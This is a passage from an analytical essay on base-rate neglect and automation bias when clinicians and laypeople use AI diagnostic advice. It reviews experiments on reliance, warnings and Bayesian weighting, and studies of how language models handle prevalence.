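Before they saw any advice from the balanced model, participants chose dengue 63% as often as the common cold, and influenza 94% as often. The balanced model's advice lowered the odds of choosing dengue over a cold by 21%, while the dengue-heavy model's advice raised them by about 58% (an odds ratio of 2.00 for the interaction).

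The answers people gave before seeing the AI's advice also changed over the trials. With the balanced model, the odds of choosing dengue fell (odds ratio 0.90), as did the odds of choosing influenza (0.87). With the dengue-heavy model, the odds ratio for dengue was 1.23 times as high, so the odds rose by about 11% instead of falling. These ratios can't refer to single trials, because a fall of 10% per trial would have almost eliminated dengue answers within the 60 trials, so they show the direction of the change more clearly than its speed. Von Felten and colleagues conclude that the dengue-heavy model amplified people's base-rate neglect over time and that the balanced model reduced it.

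The drift is the most interesting result, because people cannot be following advice they have not yet seen, but it is also one of the less certain. The researchers added the trial number to the analysis after registering their plan. Their regression has only fixed effects, so it treats 11,040 decisions by 46 people as independent, which usually makes p-values too small. The reported p-value for the change in drift (0.003) also doesn't match the z-value beside it (2.44), which would give about 0.015.

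### Taking good advice and refusing bad advice

The study also measured whether people relied on the AI at the right times, using two ratios that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong.

$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{times the person switched to the AI's right answer}}{\text{times the person was wrong at first and the AI was right}}$$

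$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{times the person kept the right answer}}{\text{times the person was right at first and the AI was wrong}}$$

Someone who always took good advice and refused bad advice would score 1 on both RAIR and RSR, while someone who always copied the AI would score 1 on RAIR and 0 on RSR. Neither ratio counts trials where the person and the AI agreed from the start, because you can't tell from those trials whether the person relied on the AI.

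The average RAIR fell from 0.55 with the balanced model to 0.12 with the dengue-heavy model, while the average RSR rose from 0.58 to 0.75. People resisted the dengue-heavy model's wrong advice somewhat more often, but they also rejected most of its right advice. Von Felten and colleagues suggest that participants noticed the systematic error and stopped trusting the tool.

Another explanation is that participants were using the base rate. Someone who believes that dengue is very rare in Europe should reject most AI advice to diagnose it. This would raise their RSR, because they would reject wrong dengue diagnoses, but lower their RAIR, because they would also reject correct ones. This counts as poor reliance on the AI in the experiment, but it is the right response under Bayes' rule for someone who accepts the stated base rates.

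### Which base rate was the right one

The stated base rates did not match the mix of patients in the experiment. The researchers generated 100,000 cases of each disease and drew the trials from those, so dengue was roughly as common as a cold, although selecting cases by whether the AI was right may have changed the proportions. Participants who followed the instructions and almost never chose dengue would have missed most of the dengue patients.

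This makes it hard to tell who neglected which base rate. According to the regression, about a quarter of first answers were dengue. Von Felten and colleagues see little neglect here, because people chose dengue less often than a cold. But a quarter is far too high compared with six local cases in all of Europe, and slightly too low compared with the data that the cases came from, where a third had dengue. The researchers also count it as neglect that people chose influenza about as often as a cold, but the two were equally common in the source data.

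A similar objection applies to the drift. A person who thinks the tool is fairly competent and sees it diagnose dengue repeatedly has some reason to conclude that dengue is common among these particular patients. On this reading, the participants revised the base rate using a biased source, rather than neglecting it. That is still harmful, since they adopted the AI's prior, but a reminder to consider base rates would not have helped them.

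The diagnoses that participants saw were also less accurate than the models usually are. To get enough disagreements for RAIR and RSR, the researchers showed 30 right and 30 wrong diagnoses from each model, so both were right only half the time. This helps because a difference in reliance then can't be due to one model being more accurate. But 50% is low for a medical tool, even with three options, and people might treat a model that is right 82% of the time quite differently.

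A cleaner version of the study would draw the patients at the stated base rates or tell participants the true mix. The researchers also asked participants for the chance that each diagnosis was correct. Those answers would measure more directly how participants used the base rates, but the paper doesn't report them.

### Chatbots that get the numbers

Image classifiers and screening tools have a training prevalence that someone could in principle look up. The large language model behind a chatbot learns from text, and nobody can say what prevalence of influenza it was trained at, so experiments are needed to find out whether its answers include base rates.

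*CogBias* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that GPT-4 neglected base rates about as often as people do. This finding is now mostly of historical interest, because models have become much better at problems that state all the numbers.

The most recent test is in Jhang (2026), *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*. Jhang gave language models 20 new scenarios, each with a base rate (1%, 10% or 30%), a hit rate and a false-positive rate, and asked for the final probability. Jhang measured base-rate use with a slope, which is how much the answer changes for a given change in the base rate, both in log odds. Bayes' rule requires a slope of 1, and a slope of 0 means complete neglect. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-8B all had slopes of 1.00. People's average answers to Kahneman and Tversky's engineer-lawyer problem, 50%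 and 55%, give a slope of about 0.12.

Jhang also tested some models on eight problems that told the same kind of story in prose. All of these models except gpt-oss-120b had step-by-step reasoning switched off. The table shows the average error in percentage points when a model gave a single estimate. The figures for the prose problems are averages over five response scales, including unusual ones such as 0 to 13.

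| Model | Structured problems | Prose problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.002 | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.002 | not tested |
| gpt-oss-120b (reasoning on) | 0.003 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.02 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 26B | not tested | 11 |
| GPT-4o mini | not tested | 16 |
| Nemotron 3.5 120B | not tested | 24 |

Qwen3-8B was almost perfect on the structured test but far off on the prose test, so the wording may matter a lot. But the structured test also let models write out their working before a final line, while the prose test asked for the estimate directly. In a later experiment, asking four models to do the arithmetic in steps cut the average error from 5.1 points to 0.8. I therefore think most of the prose errors occurred because the models didn't write out their working, not because they overlooked the prevalence.

 

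A more elaborate template, which asked for a prior, a shift and a final estimate, helped Nemotron but made Gemma, GPT-4o mini and Qwen3-8B worse.

The errors are also not all base-rate neglect. On the ordinary 0–100 scale, 14 of Qwen3-8B's 32 prose answers repeated a number from the story. Repeating the hit rate is the inverse fallacy, while repeating the base rate ignores the test result, which is the opposite mistake. Jhang's count does not separate the two.

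The models in the structured test are recent, although OpenAI released a successor to GPT-6.1 Sol in November 2026. GPT-4o mini is long out of date, and Qwen3-8B is small enough to run on a home computer. A person who types a prevalence, a sensitivity and a false-positive rate into a leading chatbot can expect the right answer, whereas most doctors in the classic experiments got it wrong.

### Chatbots that have to supply the base rate

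People who ask about a rash or a cough rarely give a prevalence, so the model has to supply its own. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both now old, a task that also left out the base rate. A man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The models estimated who was the doctor, learned that one of the two had performed surgery, and estimated again. Their answers were close to those given by Bayes' rule.

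However, this is weak evidence that the models used base rates. In at least 99% of trials, the models gave 0% as the share of nurses who perform surgery. If no nurses perform surgery, anyone who does must be the doctor. The share of doctors who are women then makes no difference, so a model that ignored this base rate would still have passed.

In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) gave models the records of intensive-care patients and had them estimate the risk that a patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours. Some prompts also included an earlier risk estimate. Raising that estimate from 10% to 90%, with the patient's current data unchanged, increased Qwen3-8B's answer by an average of 26 percentage points.

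This result may not show partial use of a prior, because the number was an earlier assessment of the same patient rather than a population base rate, and it is unclear how much weight it deserved. An earlier assessment may rest on some of the same facts as the current data, and giving it full weight would then count those facts twice. In the natural version of the task, where Qwen3-8B was given its own previous estimate, its error grew in 46% of cases and shrank in 30%. All eight models in the study, which were small to medium-sized open models, had larger average errors when given their earlier estimates.

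Qwen3-8B's probabilities were poor. Without the earlier estimate, their Brier score, the average squared error, was 0.281, which is worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% for every patient. These results are weak evidence about the leading chatbots, but they are a reason not to assume that a percentage from a language model is calibrated.

An older study, *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses* (2023), tested base rates more directly. A language model and 553 clinicians estimated the chance of disease in five cases before and after a test. For pneumonia before any test, the reference range was 25–42%, the model's median answer was 72%, and the clinicians' was 80%. For breast cancer, the reference range was 0.2–0.3%, and the model was much closer to it than the clinicians, whose median was 5%. The model overestimated the base rate in both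 cases, but by less than the clinicians did. Newer models may well do better.

*MoBayes* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 as a standalone doctor on 49 diseases and found that its accuracy dropped sharply for the rarest third. The paper attributes the drop to the training text, in which common diseases appear more often. Any doctor who uses base rates will miss more rare diseases than common ones, because the same symptoms usually have a common cause, so the drop alone doesn't show that GPT-5.4 favored common diseases too much. Whether it did depends on how common each disease was among the test patients. A test with equal numbers of each disease would penalize correct use of real-world prevalence, much as the dengue experiment did.

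How often a disease appears in text is also a poor guide to how often it appears in patients, because dramatic diseases are written about more. *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes* gives the example of a young woman with a mobile breast lump. A model that names breast cancer has picked the more prominent disease, when a harmless fibroadenoma is far more common at her age. This example comes from the paper's list of possible errors and is not a measured failure rate. Developers also can't read a disease's prevalence off the model's internal word probabilities. As the subtitle of *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* puts it, "next-word probability is not pre-test probability". The wording of the question can shift the answer too. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* warns that a chatbot may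 mirror a patient's own theory.

A user who reads "this is probably influenza" can't tell whether "probably" reflects this winter's infections, how often influenza appears in medical writing, or only a good match with the symptoms. Asking the chatbot which prevalence it assumed, and for which population, at least gives the user a number to check. If the number is wrong, the user can supply a better one and ask the chatbot to redo the calculation, which current models do well.

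## Automation bias and how it differs from base-rate neglect

Some users accept an AI's answer without checking it, so they never ask what it includes. Mikhaylova and colleagues trace research on this habit to aviation in the late 1980s. Early researchers attributed the habit to complacency, a self-satisfied state in which operators stop watching an automatic system closely. In 1996, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka and their colleagues introduced the term "automation bias" for errors people make when they use a machine's suggestion as a mental shortcut instead of looking for information and thinking it through.

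Researchers who study automation bias distinguish two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the operator follows a wrong suggestion from the machine, such as ordering a biopsy for a healthy patient because the AI flagged the scan. In an error of omission, the operator misses a problem because the machine gave no warning, such as overlooking a tumour that the AI did not mark.

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes a weak form of the bias from a strong one. In the weak form, users follow the machine without consulting contrary evidence they could easily check. In the strong form, they follow it despite knowing about that evidence. Only the strong form is clearly a mistake in weighing evidence. A doctor who accepts an AI's diagnosis without opening the patient's record might give the right weight to everything she has read. Whether she should have opened the record depends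 on how long that takes and how often the AI is wrong.

Most experiments measure over-reliance, usually as the share of the AI's wrong answers that people accept. Even an ideal user would accept some wrong answers, so over-reliance in this sense can occur without automation bias. Suppose an AI is right 95% of the time, a doctor is right 80% of the time, and the doctor can't tell which of the AI's answers are wrong. The doctor should then side with the AI whenever they disagree, which means accepting all of its wrong answers.

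### Wrong advice about mammograms

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes the best-known medical experiment, by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the researchers had made up but the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category.

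| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. They could see the mammograms, unlike the radiologists in the computer-aided detection experiment.

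The drop of up to 60 points probably overstates the harm done by wrong suggestions, because it compares them with right ones and so includes the help that people got from the right ones. Isolating the harm would require knowing how the same radiologists rated the same mammograms with no suggestion. The radiologists also had some reason to trust the tool, since they saw it get ten out of ten right before the researchers made it wrong 30% of the time. Someone who starts with no idea how accurate a tool is, and then sees that record, can reasonably expect it to be right about 92% of the time (by Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure).

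Sánchez reviews a smaller study of omissions that does have an unaided comparison. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cases that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI.

The drop harmed those patients, but Bayes' rule recommends some drop on these cases. If an AI flags 90% of cancers and 9% of healthy women, the absence of a flag has a likelihood ratio of 10% divided by 91%, or about 0.11, so it should lower a reader's estimate of the odds of cancer by a factor of about nine. A reader who makes this adjustment will miss more of the cancers that the AI misses, but will also raise fewer false alarms. Judging whether the readers adjusted too much requires looking at all the cases together, in the proportions in which they occur in practice, and the researchers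 had deliberately included more AI errors than a reader would normally meet.

It is also unclear how much of the bias is specific to automation. Sánchez cites an experiment that gave physicians the same incorrect advice and attributed it either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. Most research on automation bias lacks this comparison. If the result holds up, "automation bias" in medicine may largely be a tendency to take advice too readily, whoever gives it.

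### Wrong advice from chatbots

A chatbot's advice is harder to check than a mark on a scan. A radiologist can look at the marked spot again, but checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Sánchez suggests this may explain why AI has helped doctors more with images than with open-ended diagnosis, but nobody has tested this explanation directly.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which covered how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians got the original recommendations, and the other half got a version in which the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six.

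Physicians given the original recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed ones scored 73.3%. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases respectively. These averages cover all six cases, including the three where both groups got sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the flawed advice lowered first-choice accuracy on the other three by about 29 points, to roughly 62%, so the physicians still got most of the affected cases right.

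According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so some of the physicians in the second group may never have seen the errors. The effect on those who did was probably larger than the difference between the group averages. The trial had no group without AI, so like the mammogram experiment it can't separate the harm of bad advice from the loss of good advice. The 20-hour course did not make physicians immune, but without an untrained group the trial can't show whether the course helped.

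A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, used the same design with 72 AI-trained physicians and ChatGPT-5.1. Each physician received six recommendations, three of them flawed. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. The researchers derived the rating and traffic light from the average of three other language models' ratings. The physicians who saw this information reasoned significantly better than those who did not.

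Since the physicians saw the benchmark figure and the ratings together, the trial can't show which of the two helped. The ratings seem the more likely cause. A benchmark score is the same for every case, so it can't identify the three flawed recommendations, while a red light can flag a particular one. But the ratings may not have reduced the physicians' automation bias. They gave the physicians more machine-generated evidence, and a physician who always followed the traffic light would also have scored better.

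### The argument that over-reliance is base-rate neglect

Neither trial varied how common the diseases were, so neither can show whether the physicians who followed wrong advice had neglected base rates. Mikhaylova and colleagues argue that this is often what happens when people over-rely on AI. Their argument has five steps:

1. A user who wants to know whether a hypothesis is true, for example that a patient is ill, should treat the AI's suggestion as evidence about it.
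2. Bayes' rule requires the user to combine this evidence with the prior probability of the hypothesis, which comes from information outside the AI.
3. When people have striking evidence about an individual case, they often leave out the prior, for instance by committing the inverse fallacy.
4. People who over-rely on an AI accept its suggestion without weighing other relevant information.
5. They have therefore left out the prior, and have taken the system's reliability for the probability that its suggestion is right. This is base-rate neglect.

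Mikhaylova and colleagues claim only that this happens in many instances of over-reliance. Their evidence is mostly an analogy. Kahneman and Tversky found that telling people their evidence was unreliable lowered their confidence without moving their predictions towards the base rate. Mikhaylova and colleagues point to similar results with AI, where users of an unreliable system lose confidence but follow its suggestions as often as before.

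The argument is attractive partly because it gives a standard for judging users when nobody can check the answer. Much research on reliance assumes that the right amount of reliance depends on accuracy, so if an AI is right 80% of the time, people should follow its advice in about 80% of cases. This is of little use for decisions such as hiring, where it may take years to find out who was right. Researchers can still use Bayes' rule to assess whether the person used the relevant information.

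The weak point is the move from the fourth step to the fifth, because "other relevant information" covers much more than the base rate. In the mammogram experiment, radiologists who followed a wrong suggestion underweighted what they could see in the image, and they may have known perfectly well how common breast cancer is. The argument still works mathematically if everything the user knows before the AI's suggestion counts as part of the prior. But a reminder that a disease is rare will help only people who forgot that it is rare, and it won't make a radiologist look harder at an image.

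An experiment in a simulated court shows the same difference. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 people in Spain to judge how likely it was that three defendants were guilty. For each defendant, participants read seven testimonies that all supported the same conclusion, and received an incorrect assessment from a supposed AI. The incorrect assessments made people less accurate, especially when they saw the assessment before giving their own judgement. They underweighted testimony about a particular defendant, which is the opposite of a base rate. Base-rate neglect also can't easily explain the effect of order, because people who ignore base rates should do so whether they see the AI's assessment before or after giving their own judgement.

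Agudo and colleagues also describe a real tool, RisCanvi, that seems to fit the argument better. Officials in Catalonia use it to assess whether prison inmates will reoffend, and they disagree with it only 3.2% of the time. Yet only 18% of the inmates it rates as high risk reoffend. Officials who take "high risk" to mean "will probably reoffend" are making the mistake that Mikhaylova and colleagues describe. The agreement rate doesn't show how many officials do this, because it covers all of the tool's ratings, and an official can accept that an inmate's risk is high compared with other inmates' while thinking that he probably won't reoffend. Agudo and colleagues add that the tool does not display the 18% figure, so the officials probably don't know it.

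Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues (2026) tested their account in *Supporting Bayesian Reasoning to Mitigate Over-Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making* by reanalysing data from an earlier experiment on forensic decisions. They conclude that the biased reasoning may vary from case to case rather than being a stable tendency of particular people. If so, screening for doctors who are prone to over-reliance would make little sense, and help would have to come when doctors are making a decision.

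In the interface they propose, the user first gives a diagnosis and a probability. The system then shows the AI's suggestion with its hit rate and false-positive rate, calculates the combined probability by Bayes' rule, and lets the user move a slider to see how the result depends on the prior. This would do the arithmetic for the user, but the result would still depend on the accuracy of the prior. The family physicians who put the chance of breast cancer at 10% instead of 0.2% would have got a probability that was far too high. The calculation would also count some evidence twice if the user based the prior on the same image the AI analysed. A shadow that looks like a tumour might mislead both, and the interface would treat their judgements as independent evidence.

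### Whether a more accurate AI makes it worse

Mikhaylova and colleagues conclude from their account that improving an AI's accuracy alone may worsen over-reliance. In the earlier example, the AI flags 90% of ill people and 9% of healthy ones, for a disease that 1% of people have. Someone who mistakes the hit rate for the chance that a flagged patient is ill would put that chance at 90%, when it is actually 9%. If the developers raise the hit rate to 99% and change nothing else, the person's estimate rises to 99%, but the correct figure rises only to 10%. The error grows from 81 percentage points to 89.

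But the result depends on which kind of accuracy improves. If the developers keep the hit rate at 90% and cut the false-positive rate from 9% to 1%, the correct figure rises to 48%. The person still says 90%, so the error falls to 42 percentage points. For a rare disease, cutting false positives usually helps more than raising the hit rate, and it brings the correct figure closer to the naive user's estimate.

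Over-reliance can also increase while the total number of mistakes falls. Suppose an AI misdiagnoses 200 of 1,000 patients and its users catch half of the errors, which leaves 100 wrong diagnoses. A better version misdiagnoses 50, but its users trust it so much that they catch only 5 of the errors, which leaves 45. Over-reliance, measured as the share of the AI's errors that users accept, has risen from 50% to 90%, while wrong diagnoses have fallen by more than half.

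When the AI is much better than its users, deferring to it is usually right. Suppose again that the AI is right 95% of the time and the doctor 80% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, then when only one of them is right, it is the AI about five times out of six. If they tend to fail on the same cases, the AI's share is even higher. A doctor would need a specific reason to think the AI was wrong in a particular case before overriding it.

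The 95% figure also differs from a hit rate because it is the share of all the AI's answers that are right. A user who knows nothing else about an answer therefore commits no fallacy by giving it a 95% chance of being right. Applying the figure to a particular kind of answer would be the fallacy, because an AI that is right 95% of the time overall can still be wrong in most cases where it names a rare disease.

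There is also a good deal of evidence that people defer too little. An essay in JAMA, described in Medical Economics, argues that where AI alone consistently does better than people alone, it also does better than people and AI together. In one trial that Sánchez reviews, physicians scored 74% on diagnostic reasoning without GPT-4 and 76% with it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the trial shows that doctors can have good advice available and get almost nothing from it. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy reports that people who checked facts with an AI's help sometimes overrode it when it was 95% confident, and did worse than the AI would have done alone.

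The claim that a more accurate AI may worsen over-reliance is plausible if over-reliance means the share of wrong advice that people accept, but it is a poor reason to prefer a less accurate AI.

### Two explanations for the same answer

To find out whether over-reliance is base-rate neglect, one needs a way to measure the two biases separately. The economist David Grether introduced a suitable formula in 1980. It takes Bayes' rule in its odds form, takes logarithms so that the multiplication becomes addition, and gives each part a weight:

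$$\log(\text{posterior odds}) = a \times \log(\text{prior odds}) + b \times \log(\text{likelihood ratio})$$

Someone who follows Bayes' rule has a = 1 and b = 1. Base-rate neglect means that a, the slope that Jhang measured in language models, is below 1. When the evidence is an AI's answer, a person with b above 1 gives it too much weight, which is automation bias, and a person with b below 1 gives it too little, which is automation neglect.

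For the disease that 1% of people have and the AI whose flag has a likelihood ratio of 10, the correct answer is 9%. A person with a = 0.5 and b = 1 gives the AI the right weight but half-neglects the base rate. The weight of 0.5 takes the square root of the prior odds, which turns 1 to 99 into about 1 to 10. Multiplying by 10 gives even odds, so this person says 50%. Another person, with a = 1 and b = 2, uses the base rate correctly but overrates the AI. The weight of 2 squares the likelihood ratio, which turns 10 into 100. Multiplying 1 to 99 by 100 also gives about even odds, so this person says 50% too.

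An experimenter who asks only this question can't tell the two people apart. Asking about diseases with different base rates does separate them:

| Base rate | Correct answer | Half-neglects the base rate (a = 0.5, b = 1) | Overrates the AI (a = 1, b = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 24% | 9% |
| 1% | 9% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 53% | 77% | 92% |
| 50% | 91% | 91% | 99% |

The person who overrates the AI is wrong in every row. The person who neglects the base rate gives answers that vary too little from row to row, but is exactly right at a base rate of 50%, because the prior odds are then 1 to 1 and ignoring them changes nothing.

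The two biases also have opposite effects when the AI does not flag the patient. At a base rate of 1%, such a patient has about a 1 in 900 chance of being ill. The person who half-neglects the base rate puts the chance too high, at about 1 in 90, and the person who overrates the AI puts it too low, at about 1 in 8,000. More generally, base-rate neglect makes people trust an AI too much when it contradicts the base rate and too little when it agrees with it, while overrating the AI makes them trust it too much in both cases. This is a strong reason to treat over-reliance and base-rate neglect as different things. Experimenters would have trouble measuring the difference at such low probabilities, since all three answers are close to zero on a slider marked in percentages.

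A single pair of weights can also mislead if Mikhaylova and colleagues are right that the bias comes and goes. Suppose someone ignores the base rate completely in half of the cases and uses it correctly in the other half. Over many cases, the formula gives an average of a = 0.5, the same as for someone who always gives the base rate half its proper weight. But at a base rate of 1%, this person would answer either 91% or 9%, never the 50% that a = 0.5 predicts. An experimenter would have to look at the individual answers to notice the difference.

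When a doctor has examined the patient, the formula needs a third term for her own evidence. Automation bias can then be a high weight on the AI or a low weight on everything else, and the mammogram experiment is consistent with either. The fact-checking study distinguishes two biases toward giving the AI too little weight: people may act as if their own information were more accurate than it is, or they may ignore the AI. Studies of radiologists by Agarwal and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues estimate such weights. An experiment that varied the base rate, the AI's error rates and the source of the advice could estimate all of them at once.

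### Telling people that the AI makes mistakes

If people overrate an AI, an obvious remedy is to tell them how often it is wrong. Helena Matute's group at the University of Deusto in Spain, which also ran the courtroom experiment, tested this in three experiments, reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026). Participants played clinicians looking for a fictitious disease in tissue samples. Each sample mixed dark and light cells, and the majority colour determined whether the sample was positive. A supposed AI labelled 60 samples, getting 50 right and 10 wrong. The 10 errors were all on samples with the same 60–40 mixture. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

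Base-rate neglect can't explain over-reliance in this task. The colours settle the answer, so a participant who can see them has no use for the base rate. In the third experiment, people who worked without the AI got only 4% of the critical samples wrong, while people who had its advice and no warning got 35% wrong. This is some of the cleanest evidence that people follow a machine against what they can see for themselves. (Vicente and Matute told participants that the disease was rare, although half of the 60 samples were positive. People who relied on the stated rarity should have resisted false positives more than false negatives. If anything the results leaned the other way, but the difference was not significant.)

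The table shows how often people misclassified the critical samples, on average, while the AI was on and after it was turned off. The figures for the second experiment combine the groups that saw false positives and false negatives.

| Experiment | What people read about the AI | Errors with the AI on | Errors with the AI off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
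| | 80% of its recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
| | 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 2 (198 people online) | No warning | about 30% | about 28% |
| | AI can be biased and make errors | 17% | about 14% |
| 3 (243 people online) | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| | AI can be biased and make errors | 32% | 15% |
| | Same warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

The first experiment found no significant difference between the wordings "20% wrong" and "80% correct", which convey the same fact. The averages favoured "20% wrong", and Vicente and Matute conclude that stressing the errors works better. In the second half of the trials with the AI, "20% wrong" did significantly better than saying nothing and "80% correct" did not, but this is not enough to show that one wording works better than the other. When Vicente and Matute also accounted for which colour counted as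 positive, the overall difference between the three groups with the AI on was no longer significant (p = 0.068).

The same general warning worked well in the second experiment and poorly in the third. While the AI was on in the third experiment, people who got the warning made almost as many errors as people who didn't. Vicente and Matute argue that the warning still helped once the AI was off, because the warned group then did not differ significantly from people who had never used the AI, while the unwarned group did. However, the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other. Together, the experiments suggest that a warning may help somewhat, but they don't show that it works reliably.

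People's estimates of the AI's error rate suggest why. After the first experiment, the group that had read nothing about accuracy estimated that the AI was wrong 22% of the time, closer to the true rate of 17% than the other two groups' estimates. Yet this group followed the wrong advice most often. They had noticed roughly how often the AI was wrong, but not that its errors were all on one kind of sample. They could not have learned this from an overall error rate, just as physicians could not have learned from a benchmark score which of ChatGPT's recommendations were flawed.

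The experiments also could not have detected the main risk of warnings, which is that people will reject good advice. When the AI was right, people in every group made few errors because most of those samples were easy to classify without help. In a real clinic, an AI is useful mainly when the doctor would otherwise be wrong, so a warning that lowers trust in all its advice could cause more errors than it prevents. Warnings also do not include information about how common the disease is. In terms of Grether's formula, a warning may lower the weight on the AI's advice, but it does not change the weight on the base rate.

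## How much weight physicians give an AI's prediction

Lowering people's trust in an AI only makes sense if they trust it too much. One way to test this is to ask people for a probability before and after they see the AI's prediction, and compare the change with the one Bayes' rule requires. This is more direct than counting how often they accept the AI's wrong answers, which can't show whether they trust it too much because even an ideal user accepts some. Researchers who have compared probabilities this way in practising physicians have found that, on average, the physicians change their estimates too little.

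### Radiologists and a chest X-ray algorithm

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays of past patients at Stanford. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with an AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), or with both. The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 algorithm that uses only the image and gives a probability for each condition. The radiologists also gave probabilities and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

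Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues scored everyone against the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists. By this standard, 78% of the participants were less accurate than the AI and would have done better by copying it. But when the standard was the consensus of the other participants, the AI outperformed fewer than half of the participants.

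When the radiologists saw the AI's predictions, the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18%. Seeing the clinical history improved their accuracy on average, but seeing the AI's predictions did not, because losses in some cases offset gains in others. Accuracy rose when the AI gave a probability near zero and fell when its probability was in the middle of the range. Accuracy also rose among radiologists who had been unsure and fell among those who had been confident that the patient did not have the condition.

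This kind of harm is hard to reconcile with Bayes' rule. Someone who understands how informative a prediction is can ignore it when it is uninformative, so seeing it should not make them less accurate on average.

### Why a prediction can do harm

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the results to two errors. They use Grether's formula, which puts one weight on the AI's likelihood ratio and another on the odds the radiologist had reached without the AI. One of the errors, automation neglect, is putting less weight on the AI's likelihood ratio than on those odds.

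Automation neglect alone wastes information but can't make a physician's decision worse than it would have been without the AI. Suppose a radiologist recommends treatment above a probability of 50%, and puts a patient at 30%. The AI's prediction has a likelihood ratio of 10, so her estimate should rise to 81%. If she gives the prediction half its proper weight, she gets to 58% and recommends treatment, as she should. If she gives it a quarter, she gets to 43% and doesn't recommend treatment, but she would have made the same decision without the AI. Giving the prediction too little weight moves her estimate in the right direction but not far enough, so it crosses the threshold only when the correctly weighted estimate does too.

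A physician who gives an AI's prediction too much weight can overshoot the correct probability. If the prediction has a likelihood ratio of 2, she should raise her estimate from 30% to 46% and hold off on treatment. If she gives the prediction twice the weight it deserves, which squares the ratio, she raises her estimate to 63% and treats.

The other error is signal dependence neglect, which means treating the AI's prediction as independent of what one already knows. The radiologist and the AI look at the same X-ray, so their evidence overlaps. In an extreme case, the AI flags every X-ray that shows a certain shadow and no others. If 10% of patients are ill and the shadow is four times as common in ill patients as in healthy ones, a radiologist who has seen the shadow should put the chance of illness at 31%, and the flag gives her no new information. If she treats the flag as separate evidence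 and multiplies the odds by 4 again, she arrives at 64%.

This error can even move her estimate in the wrong direction. About 15% of the cases in the experiment were positive, so for an average patient an AI prediction of 30% is evidence for the condition, with a likelihood ratio of about 2.5. Suppose an X-ray looks so suspicious that the radiologist says 50%. If the AI usually gives much more than 30% to ill patients with X-rays like this one, its 30% is reassuring, and she should lower her estimate. If she treats it as independent evidence, she will raise her estimate instead, to 71% if she gives it full weight and to 56% even if she gives it a quarter of that weight. Her mistake is to forget that her own 50% already takes the X-ray into account. She has not neglected the base rate, because she correctly compared the AI's 30% with it.

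Agarwal and colleagues estimated the weights from the 68 radiologists who had read the same cases with and without the AI. In the best-fitting version of the model, the radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent evidence, gave it a weight of 0.26, and gave their own odds a weight of 0.88. This version reproduces the finding that when the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their estimates on average, though Bayes' rule called for lower ones. In the 22.5% of assessments where the two errors were expected to push radiologists the wrong way, the AI increased their average error by 4.2 percentage points. In the 25% where radiologists were expected to move the right way without overshooting, it cut the error by 9.5 points.

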